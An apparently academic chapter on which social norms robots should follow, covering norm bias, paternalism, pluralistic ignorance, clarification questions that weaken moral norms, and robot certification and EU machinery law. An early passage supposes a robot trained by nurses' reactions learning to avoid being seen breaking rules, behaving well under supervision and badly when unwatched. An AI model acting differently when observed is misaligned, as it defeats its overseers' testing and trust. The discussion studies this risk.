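Compliance in Kelman's sense requires a private opinion that differs from public behaviour. A robot with a fixed rule to go round people in conversation has no such opinion. It has no desire to take the short cut, so no pressure is needed to restrain it, and it behaves the same way whether or not the nurses are watching. It has not internalised the rule either, because it has not adopted a standard, although its consistency resembles perfect internalisation. The distinction between compliance and internalisation therefore does not apply to this robot. Sceptics who deny that fixed conduct can follow a norm would say that it only conforms.

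Even a robot without private motives can comply with a norm without internalising it, if its software penalises the sanction rather than the breach. In the earlier corridor example, the direct path costs 10 points and the detour 14. Suppose one robot has a penalty of 6 for passing between people who are talking, and another has a penalty of 6 for each complaint about doing so. If staff complain about 80% of interruptions, the second robot's expected cost for the direct path is 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 14.8, and both robots take the detour. If staff tire of complaining and report only half, that expected cost falls to 13 and the second robot takes the direct path. The first robot still takes the detour, because the direct path costs it 16.

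The second robot complies much as the frightened porter does, though without secret resentment. The first has something that works like internalisation, because the norm guides it without outside pressure. It still lacks the readiness Hart and Gibbard had in mind to criticise breaches of the norm and to defend it, and it may not notice its own lapses.

Designers who write the penalty by hand can choose whether a robot internalises a norm or merely complies with it, but they may not know which it does if it learns from people's reactions. A simulation can penalise every breach, but nurses can penalise only the breaches they see, so a robot trained by their frowns may learn to avoid frowns. It could then behave well in a supervised test and badly on the night shift. Setman wants robots to respond to blame, but this brings a risk of mere compliance that a robot with fixed rules does not have.

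## Which norms a robot should follow, and who decides

Engineers usually start from the norms that people already have. There are good reasons to do so, but some of those norms may be unfair, unpopular or out of date, and a robot that reliably follows the norms of its ward could follow these too.

### The case for fitting in

In *Moral Machines* (2008), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued that a robot with a social job needs some way to acquire the norms of the place where it works. Shared norms make people predictable. Pedestrians can count on strangers to keep a little distance, and people in a meeting can count on colleagues to ignore a ringing phone. Similarly, if a hospital delivery robot follows the ward's norms, nurses can walk past without watching it. Norms also spare people distress, such as when they keep a companion robot from replying cheerfully to a patient who has just told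 it about a serious diagnosis.

Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz add that robots without social and moral norms are unlikely to benefit a community, may do damage, and will not win people's trust. The scavenger hunt run by Lawrence and colleagues supports the last point, since people lost trust in a robot that behaved badly. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that people may even expect robots to sanction breaches of norms, to help coordinate work and movement in a shared space. For example, a delivery robot might tell a visitor off for leaving a wheelchair in front of a fire door.

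In 2018 Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil proposed that designers should aim for social acceptability instead of an agreed ethical theory. Much of the debate about machine ethics concerned dilemmas on which people disagree, and Rolf and his colleagues took this as a sign that researchers were asking the wrong question. They wanted robots to learn, through social rewards, what people find acceptable. This has practical advantages. For example, members of a hospital's ethics committee can agree that the staff dislike being interrupted, even if they never agree on why interrupting people is wrong. An engineer can also measure how much the staff dislike it.

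People have accepted terrible things, so the acceptability of a norm does not show that a robot should follow it. In Alabama in 1950, many white passengers would have found it acceptable for a robot conductor to send Black passengers to the back of the bus. A defender of the acceptability standard can answer that the robot must be acceptable to everyone it affects, including the Black passengers. That is a better standard, but it relies on a principle of fairness that acceptability alone does not provide.

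### Whose norms get into the robot

In 2023, the philosophers Tom Coggins and Steffen Steinert described seven problems with robots that follow social norms. They object to the assumption that norms represent good behaviour. They drew the problems from sociology and political philosophy, where scholars had mostly raised them to criticise conformity among people.

People tend to know the norms of their own groups, and often learn that another group's norms differ by breaking one. A British visitor to the Netherlands may hold out a hand to someone who is leaning in for three kisses. Coggins and Steinert call this norm bias. They imagine a company in western Europe that programs a robot receptionist by asking people who work in or study the service industry how a receptionist should behave. Most of these people will probably be Christian or irreligious, and will expect visitors to uncover their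 faces indoors. The robot therefore politely asks every visitor to do so, including Muslim women who cover themselves for religious reasons. (Coggins and Steinert mention the hijab, but that usually leaves the face visible. The request would more directly affect a woman who wears a niqab, which covers it.) The insult is unintended, but the people the company consulted were unlikely to notice the problem.

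Leaving the choice of norms to expert panels can also lead to paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. The experts pick norms they consider beneficial, and the robot enforces them on its users. A mild example is a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word. A more serious example is a robot that stands in for a doctor and orders patients to lose weight without consulting them. The swearing rule is paternalistic only if the designers wanted to improve the person who swears. If they wanted to spare other people in the room, one can still object to the rule, but not for being paternalistic.

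In both examples, the robot demands something of people. The corridor rule, by contrast, restricts only the robot, so a nurse who sees nothing wrong with interrupting can still interrupt. The objection from paternalism is therefore much stronger against norms that a robot enforces on others than against norms it only follows itself. Norm bias affects both kinds of norm, since a robot that holds out its hand to the wrong person can cause offence without demanding anything.

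Letting users vote would take the decision away from the experts, but it creates what Coggins and Steinert, following Alexis de Tocqueville, call a tyranny of the majority. If 51% want the robot to follow a norm and 49% do not, almost half the users get a robot they think behaves badly. Requiring overwhelming support would leave fewer people dissatisfied, but norms with that much support are often ones that nobody has questioned, which John Stuart Mill called dead dogmas. Coggins and Steinert give the example of the handshake, which spreads germs and obliges people to touch strangers even if they dislike it. They also point to racial segregation, which white Americans generally endorsed for much of the country's history.

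A vote's result also depends on who takes part. A hospital ward's staff might vote to have the robot play a chime outside each room at night. The patients trying to sleep would care more about it, but most will have gone home before the next vote.

### When people follow norms they dislike

People asked which norms they support may not answer honestly if they are subject to pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that the others support it. In 1996 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that many students on a college campus disliked heavy drinking and thought they were unusual in this, but drank anyway to avoid alienating their friends. Bicchieri describes parents who dislike hitting their children but do it partly because they fear that other parents, many of whom also dislike it, would otherwise think them weak.

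A robot that learned from such a group would follow the unpopular norm, and its behaviour would add to the false impression that the norm was popular. Making the robot better at following norms doesn't help. The tracking robot described earlier bows when most people bow and most expect a bow, and both conditions can hold in a town where hardly anyone likes bowing.

A hospital could detect the problem by asking two questions. Suppose 20 nurses say anonymously whether everyone ought to give way to consultants in the corridor, then guess how many of their colleagues would say yes. If 5 say yes but the average guess is 15, the norm may well exist by Bicchieri's definition, since the nurses believe that others expect them to give way. But the norm rests on a mistaken belief, and the hospital should tell the nurses so before it programs a robot to give way to consultants.

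People can also openly reject a norm and keep following it. The sociologist Allan G. Johnson called such norms paths of least resistance and compared them to a familiar route through a city, which people take because finding a better one requires effort. Coggins and Steinert apply this idea to a company whose staff sincerely believe in treating men and women equally but still listen less carefully to female managers. If these employees choose a voice for a robot that gives orders, they may recommend a masculine one because it sounds more authoritative, and a feminine one for a robot that helps people. If the company did the opposite, some employees might resent taking orders from a robot with a feminine voice and complain without recognising why.

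This example shows the designers' dilemma more clearly than the others because no choice of voice is neutral. A robot that follows the old norm reinforces a bias that the staff want to lose, but departing from the norm may sacrifice some of the comfort and trust that following norms was meant to provide.

### Norms that go out of date

Coggins and Steinert observe that a robot that updates its norms can react too slowly or too quickly when norms change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in much of Europe stopped shaking hands within a few weeks, and a robot that still offered its hand would have been encouraging a dangerous habit. Norms usually change more slowly, and the change is harder to recognise. When Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg wore casual clothes to work, they might have been breaking a norm or starting a new one, and people could only tell which from what happened later.

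The tracking robot illustrates the trade-off. It stopped bowing after 16 more greetings without a bow because it had started with a record of only 20. With a record ten times as long and the same share of bows, it would have taken 160 such greetings. Its engineers could make it count only the last ten greetings, but then five visitors in a row who did not know the custom would make it stop.

Training data can also be out of date. Researchers have used children's stories to teach programs what normal behaviour looks like, and stories from 20 years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that many parents have since given up. Until someone corrects it, a robot trained on such stories could make an old norm seem more firmly established than it is and discourage people who want to change the norm.

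### How robots change the norms around them

The last problem Coggins and Steinert raise is that robots create new norms, including some that people would not choose. They imagine a robot with a good nurse's bedside manner but none of a nurse's medical abilities. Patients have to remember not to ask it for more painkillers, and nurses have to learn not to leave patients alone with it for too long. These habits can become norms even if the robot follows every norm its designers gave it. Its presence may also spread the idea that care from an unfeeling machine is good enough.

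As evidence, they cite reports that people who regularly use voice assistants can pick up rude or odd ways of speaking, because the devices work best with direct commands. In a 2019 YouGov survey, more than half of the users questioned said they were rude to their assistants. This is weak evidence that users become ruder to people too, since someone can be curt with a loudspeaker and polite to a colleague. The reports about how users speak to other people are more relevant.

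In *Robot Rulez!?*, Störzinger and Poljansek (2022) describe a related risk, arguing that robots may make loose social practices too rigid. They reject the idea that taking part in a social practice is simply a matter of following rules, and distinguish "maximally loose" practices from "maximally rigid" ones. Chess is rigid, while a chat at the coffee machine is loose because people can change the subject, make a joke of the greeting or leave halfway through, and the others will adjust. Loose practices are also technically hard for robots.

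This could happen in the corridor without anyone intending it. At present a nurse can let a colleague pass by stepping back, nodding, or moving her chair while she keeps talking. Suppose the robot recognises only the words "go ahead". Because the robot cannot adapt to the nurses, they will learn to say those words, new staff will copy them, and after a year a nod may seem careless.

A more flexible robot would avoid this problem, but Störzinger and Poljansek see another. People change a loose practice as they go along. If a robot could make such changes and others accepted them, people would have to recognise it as a co-author of the practice, or even as a person. That conclusion seems too strong for a delivery robot. A hospital could let a robot try out a new way of asking to pass and leave the staff to decide whether to keep it, as a composer may keep a phrase that a random generator produced.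 Rigidity is the more pressing worry because it applies to the simple machines that hospitals already use.

### A question that implies consent

Robots may also weaken a norm through what they say. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, studied robots that ask for clarification. If someone tells a robot to fetch the cup and there are two cups, the robot asks which one. For efficiency, the software typically generates this question as soon as it detects the ambiguity, before any moral reasoning program has evaluated the request. If there are two people named Sean, a robot told to punch Sean may therefore ask which one. The question suggests that the robot would punch someone, even if it never would.

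The experiment used videos of the humanoid robot Pepper in a laboratory. The 58 participants first rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). They also rated what they thought the robot would believe about this. Half of them then saw a man tell Pepper to inspect "the computer", and the other half saw him tell it to knock the computer over. In both videos, Pepper asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

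At the start, participants thought knocking over a computer was clearly wrong, with ratings averaging about 2. The ratings rose more among those who heard Pepper ask which computer to knock over. The difference between the groups was about one standard deviation, which is large, although with 29 people in each group the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations. The Bayes factor was 309.6, meaning the data were about 310 times as likely if the two videos had different effects as if they had the same effect. The result for what people thought the robot believed was similar, with a Bayes factor of 331.1.

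Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the man's request might have caused the change, since only one group heard anyone propose knocking over a computer. In a later experiment, all 80 participants watched a video of a person asking Pepper to steal one of two cash boxes in an office. In half of the cases Pepper asked which box to steal, and in the other half it said that it could not steal either. Participants who heard the refusal judged stealing the box less permissible, with a Bayes factor of 18.7. The request was the same in both videos, so the robot's answer must have made a difference. But participants gave no ratings beforehand, so the experiment cannot show whether the question weakened the norm or the refusal strengthened it.

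Both experiments measured opinions just after a short video, and neither tested whether people behaved differently or still held the opinion the next day. Some participants may have inferred that the computers were unimportant, which would have changed their view of the facts rather than the norm. The experiments tested only moral norms, against destroying property and stealing. Norms of politeness might be easier to shift, since people hold them partly because of what they think others accept.

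Jackson and Williams argue in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots* that talking robots have a special influence because people treat them as members of the community. A self-driving car might also change how people drive, for example by always keeping the same distance from the car in front, but only passively. Jackson and Williams admit that they did not compare the robot with a person who also asked which computer to knock over. A human assistant might have had just as much influence, or more.

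The remedy, fairly simple in principle, is for the software to check whether a request is permissible before asking what it means. Refusals also need some care. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues consider requests that a robot has both moral and practical reasons to reject. If Pepper says only that the cash box is too heavy, a listener may conclude that it would steal a lighter one.

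### How far these are problems with robots

Of the seven problems, only robot-induced norm change requires a robot, and other technologies change norms too. Any newcomer who tries to follow local norms may bring biases from home, side with the majority, assume that people approve of the norms they follow, fall into old habits or fail to notice that a norm has changed. A human receptionist whose manager imposes a paternalistic rule will treat visitors much as the robot would.

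Robots can still make several of these problems worse. A company may install the same receptionist software in 500 lobbies. A human receptionist who sees that a visitor is upset can stop asking her to uncover her face, but a robot with a fixed rule will keep asking until somebody changes the software. The company can, however, correct all 500 robots overnight, which no manager could do with 500 receptionists. Robots are also unlikely to end pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm they privately reject because they believe others accept it. A robot trained to copy what most people do would follow that norm too.

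Coggins and Steinert think researchers should keep working on norm-compliant robots. They recommend drawing on political philosophy, which has long studied how to protect minorities, and building robots that update their norms. They also suggest involving users, including people from marginalised groups, in the design, and holding discussions in which people say whether they truly endorse a norm. They add that technical measures alone cannot solve many of the problems.

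The remedies can work against each other. A robot that updates its norms from people's behavior will be more up to date, but it will also copy paths of least resistance more faithfully. Group discussions can expose pluralistic ignorance if somebody speaks up, but fear of speaking up sustains it, so people should probably answer anonymously first.

A defender of norm compliance can also reply that a robot may need to learn local norms, as Wallach and Allen claim, even if some of those norms are bad. A robot has to know a norm to depart from it sensibly, and a robot that knew no norms would be unpredictable without being any fairer. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abandon norm compliance, but it does not settle which of the norms it knows a robot should follow.

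### Who chooses in practice

In *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting?*, Tanqueray and Larsson (2023) studied the people who currently decide which norms robots follow. Tanqueray spent a week observing the main human-robot interaction conference, held online in 2021, and interviewed three developers for 60 to 115 minutes each.

When asked which laws or guidelines informed their designs, the developers could name only the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One joked that his robot had a random button because of some law, though he didn't know what it was for. Another said she would find a robot's limitations, work out a solution and try it on her colleagues. She tested on colleagues more often during the pandemic because she could not collect data elsewhere. She also looked to the conference for ideas. A norm can therefore become part of a robot's design because it suited the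 people in one laboratory, and then spread because other laboratories borrow the solution.

Developers also choose whom to consult. One team working on robots for children in hospital asked medical professionals what was needed and what they thought of the prototype, and asked children for their views of the robot. Most developers saw themselves as enablers who help an institution do what it wants. Tanqueray and Larsson warn that this approach can reproduce the outlook of powerful institutions. A few developers were trying to challenge existing norms, including one who had programmed a robot to answer back when people abused it.

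Three interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and Tanqueray and Larsson note that a conference held online during a pandemic may not be typical. The developers were open about their influence. One said that his work inevitably reflected how he saw society. Another asked, "where is the rest of the world?" and complained that roboticists, engineers and computer scientists were discussing these questions only among themselves.

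### Who should choose

Bringing in more people does not by itself settle whose view should prevail. The table compares four options for the hospital.

| Who decides | What they can judge well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | What a rule is for, and its medical risks | They impose their own group's norms, or decide for people who could decide for themselves |
| Users in design workshops | Where a rule gets in the way of daily work | Patients are missing, and junior staff agree with senior staff |
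| A local majority | How many people share an expectation | The minority has to live with the result |
| A public body | Whether a rule treats people equally | It knows little about the ward and takes a long time to act |

Large surveys may also measure people's preferences rather than what they demand of one another. The World Economic Forum's *How can we design social robots in the most ethical and equitable* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 Dubai residents about robots in places such as shopping malls, airports and hospitals. Respondents were generally accepting of robots, preferred physical robots to on-screen avatars, and liked robots to have some human features but still look like robots. These preferences are useful to a manufacturer, but a hospital could not use them to determine what the patients on a particular ward would mind.

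Public bodies tend to work at the level of principles. In *From EU Robotics and AI Governance to HRI Research*, de Pagter (2023) proposes four ways to bring ethics into research on human-robot interaction: better ethical assessment, work on the moral competence of machines, design based on values, and debate about the wider systems around robots. These could improve how developers make decisions, but somebody would still have to choose the specific norms, such as whether a robot may pass between two nurses.

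In a post published by AI Laws, Lena Fiedler argues that neither giving every robot the same norms nor tailoring norms to each person works. A robot with one set of norms might speak only German and call everyone "sir or madam", which would exclude some people. A robot that adapts might address elderly women in German but assume that a person of colour speaks English. Fiedler concludes that robots should behave justly rather than reflect accepted norms, and she encourages engineers to build some robots that openly defy those norms. She does not think there can be a final answer, but as a guide to what is just, she points to a framework by Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow with six values, including privacy, fairness and respect for human agency. She also mentions an approach, based on Martha Nussbaum's philosophy, of judging robots by whether they increase what people are able to do and be.

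This brings back the ethical disagreements that Rolf, Crook and Steil hoped to avoid, though in a milder form. People who disagree about ethical theory can still agree that a robot should not guess someone's language from the colour of their skin. A hospital could use a short list of such principles to exclude some norms, then choose among the rest based on acceptability.

The decision could then depend on what the norm requires and of whom. The ward can set rules that restrict only the robot, such as going round people who are talking, provided that patients have a say and staff review the rules from time to time. A rule that requires something of people, or affects some groups more than others, needs a justification that the people it burdens could accept, and a majority vote is not enough. The request to uncover one's face would probably fail that test unless there was a specific need,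 such as checking someone's identity. The hospital should also authorise a member of staff to switch off a rule immediately, so that a visitor who objects does not have to wait for the next software update.

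## Standards, laws and quality marks for robot behaviour

A hospital that has chosen rules for robot behaviour then needs to buy a robot that follows them. It can test the robot on its own wards, rely on the manufacturer's claims, or ask for a certificate, which is an independent body's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Certificates are routine for batteries and brakes. Since about 2016, standards bodies have tried to extend certification to ethics, and a European law that applies from January 2027 covers how some machines respond to people.

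### How certification works

Certification needs a requirement, a test method, an assessor and a mark. For the delivery robot, the requirement might be to stop within 1 metre from its top speed of 1.2 metres per second. The test method would specify the floor, the load, the number of runs and how to measure the distance. An assessor runs the test or checks the manufacturer's records, and the mark shows buyers that the robot passed. With the brakes and reaction time assumed earlier, the robot needs 0.96 metres and passes. If it took 0.3 seconds to react instead of 0.2, it would need 1.08 metres and fail.

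A requirement can exist without a test method, an independent assessor or a certificate. "Go round people who are talking", for example, has no test method. The CE mark, which appears on machines sold in Europe, often involves no independent assessor. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer uses the mark to indicate that a machine meets the legal requirements, so the mark is not in itself a certificate.

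The meaning of a certificate also depends on what the assessor examined. A product certificate for the delivery robot would state that this model stopped in time. A process certificate would state that the manufacturer followed certain steps in designing it, perhaps listing the people the robot might upset, consulting some of them and recording its own design decisions. An organisational certificate, such as one for the quality management standard ISO 9001, covers how the whole company runs.

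Most ethics schemes deal with the design process rather than its results, probably because there is no agreed measure of ethical results. A manufacturer could therefore follow and document an approved process and still conclude that interrupting nurses is acceptable. Checking processes can be reasonable. A food inspector, for example, checks the temperature of a hospital's fridges rather than waiting for patients to fall ill. But the inspector knows how temperature affects bacteria, and there is much less evidence about which design practices produce considerate robots.

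### Safety standards and the edge of manners

The main safety standard for robots among the public is ISO 13482. Its first edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. Its drafters had little data to work from even for collisions, because, according to ISO's summary, no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed at the time.

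The draft second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), extends the standard to robots in professional service, so it suits a hospital delivery robot better. The manufacturer would still have to check that its robot was not a medical device or a driverless industrial truck, since the draft excludes both. The draft also adds requirements for cybersecurity and for robots that use lifts, and an example of how to evaluate braking distance.

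Parts of the draft come close to covering manners, such as its clauses on mental stress, autonomous decisions and whether people are aware of the robot. The clause on awareness could plausibly apply to a robot that rolls up silently behind a nurse with a full tray. But the draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety", so a robot that keeps its distance, makes itself noticed and says "Move" would probably pass an assessment. The draft also uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. If a later committee added the corridor rule with a "should", a robot could ignore it and still conform.

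In mid-2026 ISO listed the second edition of ISO 13482 as a final draft awaiting approval, and the 2014 edition remained in force. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar advertisement from the testing company Intertek, already refers to a 2026 edition, so buyers should check which edition a certificate names.

### Ethical hazards

The roboticist Alan Winfield argues that every standard rests on some ethical principle, such as doing no harm. In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, he explains that an explicitly ethical standard also addresses stated ethical concerns and is meant to remove, reduce or at least draw attention to them. He considers BS 8611, which the British standards body BSI published in April 2016, almost certainly the first such standard in robotics. Weng (2016), in *How do we regulate robo-morality?*, presented it as a standard for social robots in particular.

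BS 8611 helps designers carry out an ethical risk assessment. The first edition listed 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards included deception, loss of trust, addiction and invasion of privacy. For each hazard, the standard suggested ways to reduce the risk and to check whether the reduction had worked. BSI withdrew this edition in March 2023. According to BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), the current edition revises the material on identifying ethical risks and treats psychological and social hazards as ethical ones alongside physical hazards.

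A designer of the delivery robot could list "staff stop trusting a robot that barges in" as a hazard, choose the detour as a remedy and ask the staff whether it works. This is useful, and more than the developers Tanqueray and Larsson interviewed seem to have done. But BS 8611 is guidance, so the designer has to decide how much barging in is too much, and a robot cannot fail it as it can fail a braking test.

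In *The Need for Ethical Principles and Guidelines in Social Robots*, Van Maris, Zook and colleagues found the first edition incomplete on social behaviour. It named deception and anthropomorphism as hazards but gave a guideline only for deception. They also thought robot standards in general paid too little attention to speech, because many robots hardly talk. Their example is Jibo, a home robot that told its users, when its servers were about to close, that its time with them had been a pleasure. The owners knew the message came from the developers, but people who saw recordings online may not have.

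Their remedies would rule out much robot politeness. They propose that robots give useful information but no personal opinions, that someone check any humanlike or deceptive feature for ethical problems before it goes into a robot, and that social robots not mimic human social behaviour. They object even to a robot that swept its arm to let someone out of a lift, because the gesture suggests that the robot understands politeness. They would prefer the robot to move back and say that it will wait.

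Under these rules, "I'm sorry to disturb you" is suspect, since the delivery robot is not sorry. Most adults probably take such an apology as a polite formula, though a patient with dementia may not. A designer could usually satisfy both van Maris and a polite nurse with a sentence that is true and courteous, such as "I will wait until you have finished."

### The IEEE 7000 series and CertifAIEd

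The IEEE, an international association of engineers that also writes standards, has addressed more ethical issues than any other body discussed here. When Winfield wrote, 14 of its working groups were drafting standards in what became the 7000 series. IEEE 7000 describes a model process for dealing with ethical concerns during design. Other standards in the series cover privacy, algorithmic bias and "nudging", in which a system steers people's choices.

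The transparency standard, IEEE 7001, is closer to a product standard. Winfield, who chaired its working group, describes measurable levels of transparency for five groups: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and the general public. A robot that can answer "why did you just do that?" is somewhat transparent to its user, and one that can also answer "what would you do if I fell down?" is more so. An assessor can check both abilities. However, a robot could do well on transparency and still break a social norm, for example by driving between two nurses and explaining on request that going around them would have been 4 metres longer.

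IEEE's *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), or IEEE 7014, deals with machines that imitate aspects of human empathy. According to the IEEE working group, it covers systems that can identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states, and aims to protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation. In February 2026 the IEEE board approved an extension, IEEE 7014.1, for general-purpose AI sold as a companion, assistant or similar partner.

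Both address the worry that a machine's charm may work against the interests of the person using it. IEEE 7014 would naturally apply to Pepper's nods and murmurs in the Drexel experiment. It probably doesn't cover a delivery robot that says only "Excuse me", but it might if the manufacturer added "I can see you're having a hard day". The standard is therefore more useful for addressing excessive friendliness than rudeness.

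The IEEE launched a certification programme in October 2018. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the plan was for companies to follow set processes and for a third party to judge whether they had done so. Only organisations that paid for a corporate membership could help develop the programme, though these could include governments and charities. It later became CertifAIEd, with criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, all of which a robot could meet while still behaving inconsiderately towards people in a corridor.

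### "Adequately and appropriately"

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Annex III, which contains its health and safety requirements, includes a rule that certain machines should be adapted "to respond to people adequately and appropriately", for example through words, gestures and facial expressions. These machines should also tell operators, in a way they can understand, what the machine is going to do and why.

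Several conditions limit how far this requirement obliges manufacturers to build polite robots. It is the last of seven ergonomic principles that they must take into account when reducing the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. It applies only "where relevant", and only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate at varying levels of autonomy. The Regulation's lists of definitions do not explain "self-evolving", but the term presumably excludes a robot that follows a fixed rule. The requirement would therefore cover a robot that tracks local expectations, but not one hard-coded to keep bowing in a town where nobody bows.

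It is also unclear whom the rule protects. An operator is someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. A nurse who loads the robot and sends it off is probably an operator, but a visitor who meets it in the corridor is not. The rule requires the machine to respond to "people" and mentions operators only in connection with explanations, which suggests that the drafters had others in mind too. But the section as a whole is about the stress that operators face.

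Under the Annex's general principles, most of its requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, and a hazard is a potential source of injury or damage to health. One interrupted conversation is unlikely to damage anyone's health, though months of working beside an unpredictable machine might. The section on moving parts may help the visitor more. It requires manufacturers to adapt the prevention of psychological stress to situations in which people interact with a machine or merely share a space with it, and it is not restricted to operators or to self-evolving machines.

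"Appropriately" could mean "in a way that keeps stress low", which fits the section's heading, or "as people expect", which fits the examples of gestures and facial expressions. The first reading seems more likely to prevail in a dispute. Social norms matter on either reading, because how stressful people find a machine depends partly on what they expect of it. For example, a robot waiting half a metre behind a nurse may seem normal on a crowded ward but unnerving in an empty corridor at night.

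The Regulation therefore relies on social norms without stating any, much as the German rule on horns relies on a shared sense of what counts as a nuisance. Unlike a clause with fixed distances, this approach allows the appropriate response to change with people's expectations without anyone amending the law, but a manufacturer cannot look up what it has to do.

### How a manufacturer could show that it complies

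The manufacturer has to begin with a risk assessment. This involves setting out the intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifying hazards, estimating how severe and how likely the harm is, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and reducing it if not. For example, a robot that waits silently behind people until they move might startle someone in 1 of every 200 encounters during trials. At 100 encounters a day, that is one person every two days. If the manufacturer adds a soft chime and the rate falls to 1 in 2,000, the robot startles someone about once every 20 days.

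These invented figures would be good evidence that the chime reduced one source of stress, but not that chiming is appropriate, since patients who are trying to sleep may hate it. The manufacturer would also need evidence from patients, and would have to decide how much annoyance to them is acceptable to avoid startling nurses.

The usual short cut to showing compliance is to meet a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A machine that meets one is legally presumed to satisfy the requirements the standard covers. The draft of ISO 13482 has an annex that links it to the Machinery Regulation, so the new edition may eventually help manufacturers show compliance on collisions and perhaps on mental stress. But EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported in August that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Regulation.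 In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

That state of science arguably includes the experiments on politeness. In those by Mott and colleagues, people found a robot's formal refusals somewhat more appropriate than its blunt ones. The Regulation has no pass mark, so both might do. On the other hand, it requires manufacturers to reduce operators' stress "to the minimum possible", and a company that knew one phrase upset people less than another would struggle to justify using the worse one. (The ratings measured appropriateness, not stress, so they would not settle the matter by themselves.)

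Manufacturers also have a defence if the technology falls short. The requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the machine need only come as close to it as possible. A company could argue, for example, that no affordable camera reliably recognises a conversation in sign language. That argument would weaken as cameras and models improved.

The duty to explain planned actions is easier to test. The manufacturer could stop the robot at random moments, ask its operators what it is about to do and why, and count the correct answers. The levels in IEEE 7001 might serve as a scale.

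For most machines, no outside body has to check any of this before the sale. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists the Regulation's procedures, which range from the manufacturer's own control of production to an outside body's examination of a sample machine. EUbusiness notes that outside certification is compulsory for six categories. Two of these involve machine learning that ensures a safety function, and for a complete machine the requirement covers only the learning system. An independent body might therefore have to examine a self-learning detector that triggers the emergency stop, while the manufacturer alone assessed the software that chooses whether the robot says "Move" or "Excuse me".

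In July 2026 a European Union law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. The Commission must now add the Act's requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards cover these requirements, manufacturers can rely on standards under the AI Act. These additions mostly concern AI that performs a safety function, so they are unlikely to set rules for polite behaviour.

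The table applies the various schemes to a robot that drives slowly between two talking nurses without touching or startling them.

| Scheme | What it covers | Would this count against the robot? | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Safety of the product | Probably not | The manufacturer or a testing company |
| BS 8611 | How designers look for ethical hazards | Not if they had considered the problem | The designers |
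| IEEE 7001 | Whether people can find out why it acted | Not if it can explain itself | The designers or an assessor |
| IEEE 7014 | Systems that emulate empathy | Not unless it emulates empathy | The designers or an assessor |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety, including operators' stress | Possibly, if it is self-evolving and the nurses find this stressful | The manufacturer, then the authorities if they investigate |

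### A mark for the public

A quality mark might help shoppers, few of whom will read a risk assessment. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which Noel Sharkey and Aimee van Wynsberghe directed, planned such a mark with the consultancy Deloitte. TechRadar's *Certification for AI technology could soon be a reality* reported that the foundation feared a public backlash against AI and robots and wanted people to be able to make informed choices. An animation for the campaign showed a girl begging for a robot puppy and her mother having to accept terms and conditions that they had not seen.

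The concerns behind the mark included job losses, leaks of intimate data, unfair discrimination and emotional manipulation, the last of which is most closely connected with how robots behave towards people. TechRadar did not mention any specific requirement or test. No manufacturer had signed up, although some companies were due to take part in pilot studies. It is unclear whether any product ever carried the mark.

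Winfield suggests several ways in which voluntary standards gain force. Licensing authorities can insist on them, ethically minded customers can prefer products that meet them, professional bodies can press their members to adopt them, and governments can make them a condition of public contracts. The last route looks the most promising for hospital robots, because a public health service that buys hundreds of machines has far more influence than a parent in a toy shop and can refuse any machine without a quality mark.

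### Calo's objection

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, sat on the law committee of the IEEE's ethics initiative. When the IEEE launched its certification programme, he publicly disavowed it. He wrote that "you simply cannot certify ethics" and that claiming to do so gives an excuse to organisations that want to move past AI's real effects on society. He told IAPP that self-regulation appeals to companies because it seems to make real regulation unnecessary. He thought society should set the limits through law and official policy, as it does in health, energy and finance.

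His evidence came from privacy certification. The US Federal Trade Commission had taken action against TRUSTe, which certified companies' privacy practices, for deceiving consumers by not carrying out its annual re-certifications. The Commission had reached a similar settlement with another certifier, ControlScan, in 2010.

John Havens, who directed the IEEE initiative, replied that the programme was not self-certification and that "ethics" here meant accountability more than morals or cultural values. A company would show that it was building what it had promised and looking for unintended harm. He added that laws often refer to standards, so the two can work together. Matthew Stender, a member of the initiative's group on algorithmic bias, argued that without standards, lawmakers would have to write rules from scratch. He also doubted that national regulation could keep up with international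 technology companies.

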